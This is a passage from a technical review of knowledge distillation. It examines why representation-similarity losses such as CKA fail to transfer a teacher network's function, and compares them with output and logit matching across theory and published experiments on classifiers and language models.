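The two triangles from the comparison of losses show the readout problem. The teacher's activations for three inputs were $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the student's were $(0,2)$, $(-2,0)$ and $(2,-2)$. The student's triangle is the teacher's rotated and doubled in size, so the CKA is 1.

Suppose the teacher has a readout with three labels, whose vectors are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Each label's logit is the inner product of its vector with the activations. The teacher's logits for input 1 are 1, 0 and −1, so it predicts label 1. It predicts label 2 for input 2 and label 3 for input 3. If the student uses the same readout, its logits for input 1 are 0, 2 and −2, so it predicts label 2. It predicts label 3 for input 2 and label 1 for input 3. The two networks therefore disagree on all three inputs, even though their representations have a CKA of 1.

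The student's representation has lost nothing in this case. If the label vectors are also rotated by 90 degrees and then halved, the student produces exactly the teacher's logits. Han builds a general argument on this cancellation. Let $h$ be the activations for one input, written as a row, and let $W$ be the matrix that the next layer applies to them. For any rotation $Q$ and any positive number $c$,

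$$(c\,hQ)\,(c^{-1}Q^{\top}W) = hW,$$

so every later layer receives the same numbers as before. All the rotated and rescaled copies of a representation form what Han calls an equivalence class, and CKA depends only on the class. The function depends on more than that. It stays the same when $h$ and $W$ change together, and generally changes when $h$ changes alone. Han concludes that the function belongs to the pair of representation and readout, and that a loss computed from the representation alone cannot determine it.

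Han checked this on a small network with 16 hidden neurons, trained to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. Rotating the hidden activations and applying the inverse rotation to the next weight matrix changed the outputs by about $10^{-14}$, which is rounding error. Rotating the activations alone changed the outputs by as much as 25.5. The CKA between the rotated and original activations was 1 in both cases.

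Han also trained a student's hidden layer in this setting on a rotation-invariant loss. That student agreed with the teacher on 50% of inputs, which is chance for two classes, while a student trained on the teacher's outputs agreed on nearly all of them. But the first student's CKA was only 0.79, so its representation may have been missing information as well as being rotated relative to the teacher's. Han's restoration experiments on language models reached a much higher CKA and still did not restore the function.

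In Han's setup, the cancellation is only approximate for transformers. Many transformers apply RMSNorm before each matrix. It divides the activations by their root-mean-square size, which a rotation leaves unchanged, and then multiplies each neuron by its own learned gain. With gains of 1 and 3, the points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ come out with different lengths, even though each is a rotation of the other. The cancellation is exact only for changes compatible with the gains, such as reordering neurons together with their gains, flipping signs, or rotating among neurons with equal gains. For other rotations, the error grows with the spread of the gains.

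This limitation comes from allowing the next matrix to change only by a counter-rotation. If $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of gains and none of them is zero, replacing $W$ with $\Gamma^{-1}Q^{\top}\Gamma W$ cancels the rotation exactly. Every block that reads from or writes to the same stream of activations must also change to match. So the argument still holds for transformers, although the compensating readout is more complicated than a rotated copy of the old one.

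Stretching a representation more in some directions than in others lowers CKA, even though the next layer can undo the stretching. Two networks can therefore compute exactly the same function with a CKA well below 1. Networks with a CKA of 1 can also compute different functions.

A student can match the teacher's readouts as well as its representations and still compute something else if the two are compared separately. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, construct two networks with five labels and two-dimensional representations. The second network's representations are the first's rotated 45 degrees counter-clockwise, and its label vectors are the first's rotated 45 degrees clockwise. The representations are a perfect linear match, and so are the label vectors. But the angle between representations and label vectors has shifted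 by 90 degrees, so the second network gives label 2 to inputs that the first gives label 1, and label 3 to inputs that the first gives label 2.

In most distillation, the readout is trained too, on labels or the teacher's outputs, so it can adapt to whatever orientation the student's representation takes. The risk of the student computing something else is greatest when the representation loss is the only loss, because the layers after the matched one then receive no gradient and stay as they were.

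Although plain squared error is sensitive to rotation, a student that brings it to zero has the teacher's activations in the teacher's own coordinates, so the teacher's readout works on them unchanged. Losses that ignore rotation are more flexible but don't guarantee this.

### Directions with little variance

Retraining the readout cannot help if the student's representation lacks the information that the answer depends on. CKA can be very high even then.

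Suppose each input has two properties, $a$ and $b$, each either +1 or −1. In a set of photographs, $a$ might be the background (grass or sand) and $b$ the animal (cow or camel). The probe set contains all four combinations. The teacher's features are $(3a,\,b)$ and its answer is $b$. The student's features are $(3a,\,0)$.

Both sets of features already average zero. The entries of the two Gram matrices for inputs $i$ and $j$ are

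$$K_{ij}=9a_ia_j+b_ib_j,\qquad L_{ij}=9a_ia_j.$$

Over the 16 pairs, the products of matching entries sum to $16\times 81=1296$, because the cross terms cancel. The squared entries of $K$ sum to $16\times 82=1312$, and those of $L$ to 1296. Therefore

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{1296}{\sqrt{1312\times 1296}}=\frac{9}{\sqrt{82}}\approx 0.994.$$

Yet no readout of the student's features can tell cows from camels better than chance. The features are identical for a cow on grass and a camel on grass, so any readout, however deep, gives both the same answer and gets exactly one right. The same is true of the two photographs on sand.

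The animal accounts for 10% of the variance in the teacher's features, but CKA uses squared Gram entries, and the animal contributes only 1/82 of their sum. If the background feature were $10a$ instead of $3a$, the CKA would be 0.99995 and the student's accuracy would still be at chance.

Two other students show how little the score has to do with the answer. One has features $(3a,\,0.001b)$ and the other has $(0,\,b)$.

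| Student's features | CKA with the teacher | Squared error after a learned projection | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3a,\,0)$ | 0.994 | 4 | 50% |
| $(3a,\,0.001b)$ | 0.994 | 0 | 100% |
| $(0,\,b)$ | 0.110 | 36 | 100% |

CKA is the same to three decimal places for a student that can only guess and one that can answer every input correctly. The learned projection separates those two students because it can multiply the second feature by 1,000, though a readout that did the same would also multiply any noise in that feature by 1,000. But the projection gives its worst score to the student that kept only the animal, which is all the task requires. Both measures score how much of the teacher's representation the student has, including parts that don't affect the teacher's answer.

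Bhattarai and colleagues prove three related results for features that are centered and scaled to length 1. They call two representations perfectly aligned if all their inner products agree. In the first theorem, they start with a perfectly aligned pair and move all the teacher's inner products a small fraction of the way towards 1. The CKA distance is then at most that fraction, but the total disagreement between the Gram matrices can grow in proportion to the number of features.

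The theorem is about geometry, and it implies less about function than it seems to. Moving every inner product towards 1 amounts to shrinking all the features slightly and adding the same constant to each. A readout with a bias term can undo both changes. Centering the features again would also remove the constant, and CKA would return to exactly 1. A figure in the same paper is closer to the photograph example. In it, many features sit at two opposite points, and some of them move slightly, each in a different new direction. A student with only the two points still gets a CKA score of nearly 1, even though it lacks the new directions.

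By the second theorem, a learned projection with zero error guarantees equal inner products only if it is effectively a rotation, except in special cases where the student's features don't use all their dimensions. In the table, the student with $0.001b$ has zero projection error but a very different geometry from the teacher's. This matters less for function than for geometry, because the teacher's readout can be applied to the projected features. By the third theorem, the Procrustes distance is zero exactly when all the inner products agree. A student with zero Procrustes distance therefore has every direction at its proper size, but may still need a rotated readout.

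Small mismatches also matter more in some layers than in others. Han moved blocks of layers from perturbed copies of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B into a fresh copy. A transplant counted as successful if the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, less than doubled. Of 135 transplants, 64% succeeded, and a higher CKA at the boundary generally made success more likely. But transplants near the output, such as layers 20 and 21 of 24, failed even with a CKA of about 1.00. Han attributes this to layers near the output amplifying small mismatches. Another possible explanation is that the last layers relied on the directions that were missing or distorted.

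### Inputs outside the probe set

If the probe set for the same teacher contains only cows on grass and camels on sand, $a$ and $b$ are always equal. The teacher's features are then $(3,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$, and the student's are $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$. CKA is exactly 1, and a learned projection has zero error. The student can even classify every probe image correctly by inferring the animal from the background, but it will then misclassify every camel on grass and every cow on sand.

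The problem arises with any finite probe set, however well chosen. One can add to the student's activations a term that is zero on every probe input and takes any value elsewhere, without changing any loss computed on the probe set. In one of Han's restoration runs, CKA was 0.998 on text from the training domain and 0.53 on text from another.

Output matching has the same limitation because it also compares the networks only on the inputs it is given. Han notes that if the teacher's function were linear, a few inputs would determine it everywhere. A deep network's function is far less constrained, so the student's inductive bias determines how it behaves between and beyond the training inputs. A student with an architecture like the teacher's may therefore behave similarly on those other inputs, but the matching loss would be only part of the reason.

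Two networks with identical representations can also give different answers outside the probe set because their readouts differ. Nielsen and colleagues construct two networks with the same two-dimensional representations and the same eight labels, except that the second network swaps the vectors for labels 5 and 6, and those for labels 7 and 8. In the data, every input that gets label 5 or 6 lies exactly halfway between the two vectors, so both networks split their probability evenly and the swap makes almost no difference. But on a new input slightly nearer to one vector than the other, one network would answer 5 and the other 6. The same holds for labels 7 and 8.

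### Do matching outputs imply matching representations?

So far the representations matched and the functions differed. Nielsen and colleagues study the converse, for the last representation before the output. They write the logit of label $y$ as

$$u_y(x)=h(x)\cdot w_y,$$

where $h(x)$ is the representation, with $m$ dimensions, and $w_y$ is the label's vector in the readout. Language models have this form, and so do many image classifiers.

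An earlier theorem shows that if two such networks assign exactly the same probabilities to every label for every input, their representations are equal up to an invertible linear map. The theorem requires that there are more labels than dimensions and that both the representations and the differences between label vectors span all $m$ dimensions. It holds because the probabilities determine the difference between any two labels' logits, which is a linear function of $h(x)$. With $m$ independent differences, one can solve for $h(x)$.

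Trained networks never have exactly equal outputs, so Nielsen and colleagues ask what follows when the outputs are merely close. They measure closeness by the logit distance,

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2=\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert u(x)-u'(x)\rVert^2,$$

after shifting each network's logits so that they average zero over the labels. For similarity they use the mean canonical correlation, $m_{\text{CCA}}$. It finds the pairs of directions, one from each representation, along which the two are most correlated, and averages those correlations. It equals 1 exactly when the two representations are linear transformations of each other. They prove that

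$$m_{\text{CCA}}\;\geq\;1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m},$$

where $\mu_m$ is the variance of the teacher's logits along the weakest of the $m$ directions they use. The same bound holds for the label vectors.

Close logits therefore imply linearly similar representations, but how close they have to be depends on the teacher. With 10 dimensions, a squared logit distance of 0.5 and a smallest variance of 1, the bound guarantees a mean correlation of at least 0.95. If the smallest variance is 0.01, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing, because a student can drop a direction that hardly affects the teacher's logits while barely increasing the logit distance.

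Standard output matching minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_y p_y\log(p_y/q_y)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. This equals the usual soft-target loss at a temperature of 1, apart from a constant that depends only on the teacher. Each label is weighted by the teacher's probability for it, so large errors on labels with very low teacher probability add almost nothing to the loss.

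Nielsen and colleagues show the consequence with an example that has two outcomes. The teacher gives them probabilities $\tau$ and $1-\tau$, and the student gives them $\tau^2$ and $1-\tau^2$. If $\tau$ is 0.001, the student underestimates the rare outcome by a factor of 1,000 and the squared difference in log probability is about 48, but the KL divergence is only 0.006. As $\tau$ shrinks further, the KL divergence goes to zero while the difference in log probability grows without limit.

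A guarantee is possible if both networks give every label a probability of at least $\tau$, with $\tau$ below one third:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\;\leq\;\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}.$$

With 33 labels, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/33, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least about 1,600. A KL divergence of 0.01 would therefore allow a squared logit distance of 16. Real classifiers give many labels far less than 1/33, and at a minimum probability of one in a million the factor is over 700 million. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the dependence on $\tau$ can't be improved except in the logarithm. In the other direction, the squared logit distance is always at least twice the KL divergence, so a small logit distance guarantees a small KL divergence.

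They tested the difference on SUB, a set of synthetic bird images with 33 classes. Each image also has one of 33 annotated attributes, such as a crest color. They trained teachers with 10-dimensional representations on both the classes and the attributes, so that a linear classifier could read either from the representation. The students had the same architecture and learned only from their teacher's outputs. One group minimized the KL divergence, another the absolute differences between logits, and a third the squared differences. The results are averages over five teachers with five students each.

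| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| KL students | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Absolute logit difference | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Squared logit difference | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

The KL students were slightly more accurate than their teachers on the bird classes but lost almost all of the attributes, where guessing would score 3%. The logit students kept most of the attributes. When Nielsen and colleagues varied the students' width from 2 to 10 dimensions, the KL students soon reached the teacher's class accuracy but did poorly on attributes at every width.

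This fits the theory, because the logits of unlikely classes can carry information about the attributes. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if an attribute is linearly readable from the teacher, the best linear readout from the student has an error of at most a multiple of the squared logit distance. The logit students lost 17 to 20 percentage points of attribute accuracy despite a mean correlation of 0.99. That mean covers ten directions, so it can be high even if one direction matches less well, and some attributes may have depended on that direction.

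The experiment doesn't isolate the choice of loss as cleanly as the theorem does. On SUB, the logit students also ended with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize KL. The KL students were further from the teacher by both measures, so part of their failure may be slow or incomplete optimization. They also gave the right class while their full set of logits was far from the teacher's, so the result doesn't show that networks with the same function have different representations.

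The pattern also appeared, though less sharply, on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The KL students had a mean correlation of 0.52 with the teacher, compared with 0.77 and 0.76 for the logit students. Class accuracy was 48% for the KL students and 49% for the logit students. The teacher and student were ResNets of different sizes, so the effect doesn't require identical architectures.

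Logit matching also has a drawback, because it trains the student to copy the teacher's logits for unlikely labels even when they are mostly noise. Raising the temperature in ordinary output matching is a compromise between the two losses.

The guarantees cover only the final representation, mostly for networks of equal width, and they hold only when there are more labels than dimensions. Language models with large vocabularies usually meet that condition, but a ten-class image classifier with hundreds of neurons in its last layer does not. Nielsen and colleagues ran no experiments on language models. They also point out that, although a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee similar representations, networks trained with closely related losses often do end up with linearly similar ones, perhaps because of how training proceeds in its early phases.

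### When a match does fix the function

A student that matches its teacher's representations also computes the same function if the map that aligns their representations also aligns their readouts. Nielsen and colleagues define a dissimilarity measure that requires this. They choose one label as a reference and $m$ others, and use both networks' label vectors to compute the linear map that should take the student's representation to the teacher's. They then average the distance between the mapped representation and the teacher's over all inputs and all choices of labels. If the map is invertible for every choice, the measure is zero exactly when the two networks' logits agree on the data.

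The triangles show how this measure differs from CKA, which is 1 in both of the following cases. If the student uses the teacher's readout unchanged, the computed map is the identity, and the measure's squared value is 20/3, the squared error averaged over the three inputs. If the student's label vectors are rotated and halved, the map moves the student's triangle exactly onto the teacher's, and the measure is zero.

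An experimenter can also guarantee a compatible readout by construction. Suppose a regressor $r$ predicts the teacher's final representation from the student's, and the student then passes that prediction through a copy of the teacher's readout. Let $e(x)$ be the regressor's error on one input. The student gives the teacher's answer $y$ if, for every other label $z$,

$$\lVert e(x)\rVert\,\lVert w_y-w_z\rVert \;<\; u_y(x)-u_z(x).$$

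The condition is that the error must be too small to close the gap between the teacher's top logit and any other. An average error over the data, or a CKA score, doesn't establish this for each input. In the photograph example, let the label vectors be $(0,1)$ for cow and $(0,-1)$ for camel. The teacher's gap is 2, the label vectors are 2 apart and the student's error has length 1, so the condition just fails and the student's two logits tie. An error of the same length in the background feature would change no answers, because the readout gives that feature no weight. The condition is therefore sufficient but stricter than necessary, and a loss that weighted errors by their effect on the teacher's logits would come closer to measuring what matters for reproducing the teacher's answers.

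If the match is at an earlier layer, the later layers must also not amplify the error too much, and that amplification is harder to bound. At any layer, the condition applies to one input at a time, so extending it beyond the probe set requires either an assumption about the two networks, such as linearity or a shared inductive bias, or a direct test on other inputs.

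## What does a representation loss transfer, alone and alongside output matching?

A representation helps a student only if the student's later layers can use it, so what a representation loss transfers should depend on where those layers come from. In published experiments, their weights range from random to copied from the teacher's output layer. One of the worst results for representation losses comes from Han, who damaged a language model and then retrained it towards the original.

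### Restoring a damaged model

Han's teacher was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer language model. Han made the student by copying the teacher and randomizing the weights in some or all of its layers. In the main comparison Han randomized all 24, so the student kept only the teacher's embeddings, the table that turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector. Qwen2.5-0.5B also uses this table in reverse to score possible next tokens, so the student still had the teacher's output layer.

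Han retrained one student on the CKA loss, one on output matching and one on both, without labels, and tested them on new text.

| Training loss | CKA with the teacher | Perplexity relative to the teacher's | Next-token agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA only | 0.999 | about 3 million times | about 0% |
| Output matching only | 0.894 | 1.02 times | 99% |
| Both | 0.992 | 1.07 times | 92% |

The CKA student predicts text worse than uniform guessing would. The teacher's perplexity on text like this is about 23, so the student's is about 70 million. Giving all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would produce a perplexity of 151,936, so the student must be giving the correct tokens extremely low probabilities.

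Adding the CKA loss to output matching raised CKA from 0.894 to 0.992, but agreement fell by seven percentage points. The score of 0.894 is also less informative than it looks, because Han's partly damaged models scored about 0.90 before any retraining, which leaves little room on the scale between a damaged model and a perfect match.

The same pattern held when Han replaced only 40% of the middle layers. The CKA loss alone brought CKA to 0.998, but perplexity was still 742 times the teacher's and agreement was 2%. Adding output matching brought perplexity to 1.01 times the teacher's and agreement to 98%.

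Han repeated the mild version on two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose output layers are separate from their embeddings. In the 7B model, the CKA loss again restored the representation (to about 0.97) but not the predictions. Adding output matching brought perplexity to 2.3 times the teacher's with the output layer frozen, and to 1.2 times with that layer trained too. Han concludes that a separate output layer must be trained to fit the orientation of the student's representation. But the damage did not change that layer, so it was already identical to the teacher's, as in the small model. The extra trainable weights alone may explain the improvement.

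A student can match its teacher's perplexity and still predict different tokens. The Llama student's perplexity equaled the teacher's (a ratio of 1.00), but the two models disagreed on one next token in five.

Output matching restored the function only on the kinds of text that Han used for retraining. The 7B student with the trained output layer agreed with its teacher on 94% of tokens from the training domain but only 7% of tokens from another domain, where its perplexity was 211 times the teacher's. After Han mixed text from the second domain into the training data, agreement there rose to 82% and perplexity fell to 1.4 times the teacher's. For Llama, the same change raised agreement on the second domain from 12% to 92%. These gaps are probably larger than an ordinary pretrained student would show, because random layers contain nothing learned from earlier training.

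### One token against the whole sequence

The comparison between the two losses has a serious flaw. Han applied the CKA loss only to the last token of each text, but applied output matching to every token. Perplexity and agreement both average over the model's predictions at every position, not just the last.

Output matching also failed when Han applied it to the last token only. The KL divergence fell to 0.03 at that token but stayed at about 6 over the full sequence. Perplexity was more than 700 times the teacher's, close to the ratio of 742 that the CKA loss left after mild damage.

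The CKA score of 0.999 may have the same limitation. Han defines a representation as a table with one row per probe text, so the score probably compares only one position per text, while the perplexity depends on all the others.

The main comparison therefore changed both what the student matched and at which tokens. Han doesn't report two measurements that would help separate these effects, which are the results for a student trained on the CKA loss at every token and the existing CKA student's error at the last token, where it was trained. If that student's predictions were badly wrong even at the last token, the number of positions couldn't be the whole explanation. Han also trained a student on plain squared error, which, unlike CKA, fixes the orientation and should suit the teacher's output layer, but reports only that student's CKA (0.967 with all the middle layers replaced).

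The student was a damaged copy of the teacher, with the same architecture and embeddings and, in the mild version, some intact layers. This made restoration easier than ordinary distillation, so 99% agreement is a generous estimate of what output matching achieves elsewhere, and the failure of the CKA loss is more surprising. But the random layers had no working function to preserve, so a loss that failed to rebuild a broken model might still improve a working one.

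The ablation shows only that a model can have a CKA near 1 with its teacher and be useless. CKA's invariance to rotation already guaranteed that this was possible. The ablation doesn't measure how much less a CKA loss transfers than output matching when both cover the same tokens.

### Separately pretrained models

Another of Han's experiments avoids both problems. The student was an undamaged Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the teacher was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a wider model that was pretrained separately. The representation loss was a squared error, computed after a learned projection at several layers and averaged over tokens. Han trained each student for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text, with three random seeds and no labels.

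The student's perplexity before distillation was 21.15. Output matching lowered it slightly, to 20.77. The representation loss alone raised it above one million in all three runs. The two losses together gave 20.94, which is slightly worse than output matching alone, and the result was worse for every seed.

This is better evidence that a representation loss can destroy a function than the restoration study is, but the projection probably accounts for much of the damage. The finished student runs without the projection, and its output layer, which received no gradient, was still fitted to the old activations. Han doesn't report feeding the projected activations into the teacher's output layer, a test that would show whether the student had learned something its own output layer couldn't use.

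Han tested whether a poorly trained projection explained the representation loss's failure, using tiny transformers and an artificial language and computing the best linear projection afresh at every step. Agreement with the teacher was 3% for the representation loss alone, 21% for output matching alone and 23% for both. The representation loss failed again, but output matching also left the student disagreeing with its teacher most of the time, so the test is a poor model of successful distillation.

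### When the student has a suitable readout

Several methods for image classifiers supply the readout that a representation loss alone does not provide. SimKD, for example, attaches the teacher's final classifier to the student and trains the layers below it, through a small projector, to reproduce the teacher's final features. If the feature error is small enough, the student is guaranteed to give the same answers as the teacher.

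Softmax regression distillation also uses the teacher's classifier, but as part of the loss. It passes the student's features through the classifier and compares the result with what the teacher's features produce. Function-consistent distillation extends the idea to earlier layers by passing the student's features through all the teacher's later layers. In its simplest form, such a loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}}=\big\lVert W_T\big(r(s(x))\big)-W_T\big(t(x)\big)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

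where $s(x)$ and $t(x)$ are the student's and teacher's activations, $r$ is the regressor and $W_T$ is the teacher's readout.

For the cow and camel photographs, the squared error after a learned projection was 4 for the student that kept only the background and 36 for the one that kept only the animal. Measured through the teacher's readout, whose logits are $b$ and $-b$ for the animal feature $b$, the errors are 8 and 0, so the student that can do the task now has the lower loss.

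A representation loss that compares outputs computed by the teacher's later layers is partly output matching. Its success would support the view that a representation carries a function when paired with a suitable readout, but it wouldn't show that matching the features alone is enough to transfer that function.

Training a new readout is another solution, but it makes the source of the student's behaviour harder to identify. FitNets trained the readout on the teacher's outputs, and Cooper and colleagues trained it on labels. In both cases, the representation loss can supply useful features, but the student learns how to use them from the outputs or labels.

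Language models offer a cleaner test when teacher and student already share an output layer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *OPRD*, using on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own responses and the teacher processes the same text to provide a training target at each token. Ordinary on-policy distillation trains the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, whereas OPRD trains it to match the teacher's activations, scaled to length 1, at all 28 layers and over the last 2,000 tokens of each response.

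The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after further reinforcement learning. Before distillation, the average cosine similarity between their last-layer activations was already 0.95, so no projection or rotation was needed. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts at each competition problem.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2022 and 2023 |
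|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50.8% | 35.6% | 79.5% |
| Student before distillation | 32.9% | 21.9% | 62.2% |
| Output matching, 16 likeliest tokens | 47.1% | 34.0% | 76.5% |
| Activation matching only | 49.8% | 34.6% | 79.1% |

Activation matching nearly closed the gap without comparing outputs, so matching representations can transfer performance. It took 563 minutes instead of 812 because it skipped the large computation over the vocabulary.

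The advantage over output matching is less certain, partly because each AIME set has only 30 problems. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LastOPD*, trained the same pair for 62 steps instead of 500 and got mixed results. Activation matching scored higher on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems (87.2% to 86.0%), and on the mean of eight benchmarks (63.5% to 62.4%), but output matching scored higher on AIME 2024 (49.8% to 47.7%).

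### When teacher and student differ in size

Activation matching did worse when Yang, Zhu and colleagues distilled Qwen3-4B into the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The two models differ in width and depth, so the researchers first fitted projections that mapped both into a shared eight-dimensional space, then froze the projections. Activation matching raised the student's average accuracy on the three sets of problems from 2.8% to 11.2%, while output matching on sampled tokens raised it to 15.3%. Training the activation-matched student further with output matching brought it to 13.6%. Their explanation is that activation matching leaves the output layer untrained.

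The activation-matched student did resemble the teacher in one respect, the length of its responses. They averaged 5,333 tokens, compared with 4,451 for the teacher and 16,020 for the output-matched student. The activation-matched student also repeated itself less than the output-matched one. Activation matching may have transferred some of the teacher's behavior that output matching missed, but a student's answers can also be shorter for other reasons.

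Yang, Fang and colleagues found that training longer with the same recipe can sharply reduce the student's accuracy. In the MATH-500 validation runs, accuracy rose from 25% to 46% in the first 10 steps, then fell to 11% by step 62. After the collapse, about two thirds of the student's answers were short, neatly formatted and wrong. Yang, Zhu and colleagues had reported the checkpoint with the best average on their three benchmarks, which would hide a late decline like this.

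Accuracy collapsed even as the cosine similarity that the loss optimized rose from 0.97 to 0.98. Before distillation, the middle layers of the two models already had a CKA of 0.99, although the teacher solved 83% of the problems and the student about 24%. A few neurons with very large activations produced much of that similarity, but when the researchers excluded them from the loss, final accuracy fell further, to 5.6%. Pairing layers by CKA instead of by depth didn't prevent the collapse either.

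Adding output matching prevented it. On the full MATH-500 test, activation matching alone scored 12.1%, output matching alone 53.4%, and both together 53.7%. The researchers suspect that paired layers serve different functions in the two models. The teacher's final answer becomes readable only in its last two layers, while the student's emerges gradually, so the loss may force student layers to produce representations that the rest of the student can't use.

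Training on a teacher's activations can be unstable even within one model family. In *Latent-MOPD*, Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B student on the activations of three related teachers, which specialized in mathematics, code and logic. When each update used one teacher, the student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 84.1% to 91.7%. When they mixed the same examples so that several teachers contributed to each update, accuracy fell to 9.8% by step 30 and recovered only to 43.2% by the end of training.

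### A relational loss that works alone

*SimOPD* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against a broad reading of Han's result. Its loss is purely relational, so it never sets the orientation of the student's activations. For the teacher and the student separately, the method averages the last-layer activations over a response into one vector, then compares that vector with those of up to 2,048 earlier responses. This gives each network a probability distribution over the earlier responses, with more weight on the more similar ones, and the student learns to match the teacher's distribution.

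In one experiment, the teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, an earlier stage of the same model. Averaged over mathematics and code, the student scored 30.2% before distillation and 45.0% after training on the relational loss alone. Output matching on sampled tokens gave 40.6%, and both losses together gave 45.6%. The teacher scored 55.6%.

This result is consistent with Han's theory but surprising given his experiments. The most likely explanation is the starting point. The *SimOPD* student already had layers that worked together, and training could adjust them without disrupting that, whereas Han's student had to learn such layers from scratch. The *SimOPD* loss also covered many tokens of each response rather than only the last one. Starting with a working student isn't enough to prevent collapse, though, since Han's undamaged 0.5B student collapsed under a projection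 loss. Two networks from the same model family may need smaller changes than two networks of different widths.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the teacher's knowledge. One vector per response carries very little information about how to solve a problem. In the *LastOPD* experiments, the smaller Qwen base model averaged 24% on MATH-500 before distillation, but solved 72% of the problems at least once in eight attempts. A loss that made such a model more consistent could raise its average score a lot without teaching it much mathematics. *SimOPD* reports benchmark scores, which can't distinguish greater consistency from knowledge gained from the teacher.

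### What the loss adds to output matching

Researchers usually add a representation loss to output matching, and the gains are then smaller. Bhattarai and colleagues tested their Procrustes and Gram matrix losses on classification with BERT models and instruction following with OPT models, and report statistically significant improvements of up to 2 percentage points. That figure is their largest gain, and some of their comparisons are with other representation losses, such as CKA, so it doesn't estimate what representation losses in general add to output matching. They also report that Dasgupta and Cohn (2025) found CKA did better than a learned projection across model sizes and tasks. That finding, too, is mainly evidence about which representation loss to choose.

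The larger recent gains come from using the representation loss briefly. Yang, Fang and colleagues match only the last-layer activations, which feed directly into the output layer. Over the first 10 steps, they reduce the weight of this loss to zero while raising the weight of output matching from zero to one. They use output matching alone for the remaining 52 steps. The table compares this schedule with using both losses throughout, for three pairs of models on MATH-500.

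| Teacher and student | Output matching only | Both throughout | Activation loss for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 53.4% | 53.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.4% | 49.0% | 53.5% |
| JustRL-1.5B into R1-Distill-1.5B | 86.0% | 84.5% | 83.4% |

The brief representation loss added 5.6 and 4.0 points across model sizes, and raised the mean of eight benchmarks by 3.9 and 2.1 points. For the closely related pair, it lowered the MATH-500 score to slightly below the student's starting point of 83.7%, although the eight-benchmark mean was half a point higher than with output matching alone.

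These are single runs, and the result is sensitive to the schedule. With the 4B teacher, shortening the window to 5 steps or lengthening it to 15 reduced the score to about 54.5%, only one point above output matching. Switching abruptly from one loss to the other at step 10 gave 50.5%. Raising the output-matching weight gradually, with no activation loss, gave 54.2%, so the schedule itself accounts for a little of the gain. Replacing the activation loss with one that compared Gram matrices over positions in a response gave 46.2%, so the *SimOPD* result doesn't carry over to every relational loss.

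Fang, Hong and colleagues applied a similar schedule to their three specialist teachers. In the same-family experiment, they matched the last three layers without a projection. Each update matched both the activations and the outputs of one domain's teacher, and the activation loss faded over that teacher's first 10 updates. They combined nine benchmarks by scaling each score so that 0 is the student's starting performance and 1 is the best teacher's performance on that benchmark.

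Output matching scored 0.90 on this scale. Activation matching alone scored 0.64 with all layers and 0.73 with the last three. Using both losses at constant weights scored 0.94, and the fading schedule scored 1.05. The combined student beat the output-matched student on all nine benchmarks and the best teacher on five.

The gains also held with three larger teachers from separate development lines. The student had 1.5 billion parameters and each teacher had 7 billion, so the method used a trainable projection and matched only the last layer. On six benchmarks, output matching alone scored 0.16, and combining it with activation matching scored 0.26. Activation matching alone scored −0.05, slightly worse than no distillation.

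A student that beats its best teacher on five benchmarks must be doing more than copying that teacher. It might be combining what the three specialists know, or benefiting from a better start to training. To look for the teachers' influence, Fang, Hong and colleagues compared next-token probabilities at positions where the teachers disagreed. On mathematics problems, the output-matched student was closest to the code teacher, while the combined student was closest to the mathematics teacher. Cosine similarity to the mathematics teacher minus similarity to the closest other teacher was 0.065 higher for the combined student. On code and logic problems, both students were already closest to the right specialist. The activation loss therefore brought the student closer to a particular teacher's predictions, but the change was clear in only one of the three domains.

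## Do students give the teacher's answers more often than networks trained without it?

Distilled students usually agree with their teachers more often than control networks do. When the student has as much training data as the teacher had, the increase in agreement ranges from almost nothing to six or seven percentage points, and includes agreement on the teacher's mistakes.

### Students that could have matched their teachers

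Stanton and colleagues trained students on the teacher's outputs alone, without labels, so that matching the teacher was the only objective. In their first, easy case, the teacher was a small digit classifier that was trained on only 200 handwritten digits and was about 85% accurate. The student had the same architecture and learned from the teacher's outputs on hundreds of thousands of handwritten characters. After training, it agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images.

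Agreement between student and teacher was much lower for larger networks. When a 56-layer network taught a student with the same architecture on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80%, even with the largest set of extra synthetic images. On two other data sets, agreement was higher but still far from complete.

| Teacher | ImageNet photographs | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 85.5% | 86.5% |
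| Ensemble of three | 87.8% | 89.8% |
| Ensemble of five | 88.4% | 90.8% |

The IMDB figures look better than they are, because a review has only two possible labels. As *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) explains, two classifiers with accuracies $a$ and $b$ that make their errors independently are both right or both wrong on a share

$$c_{\text{exp}} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

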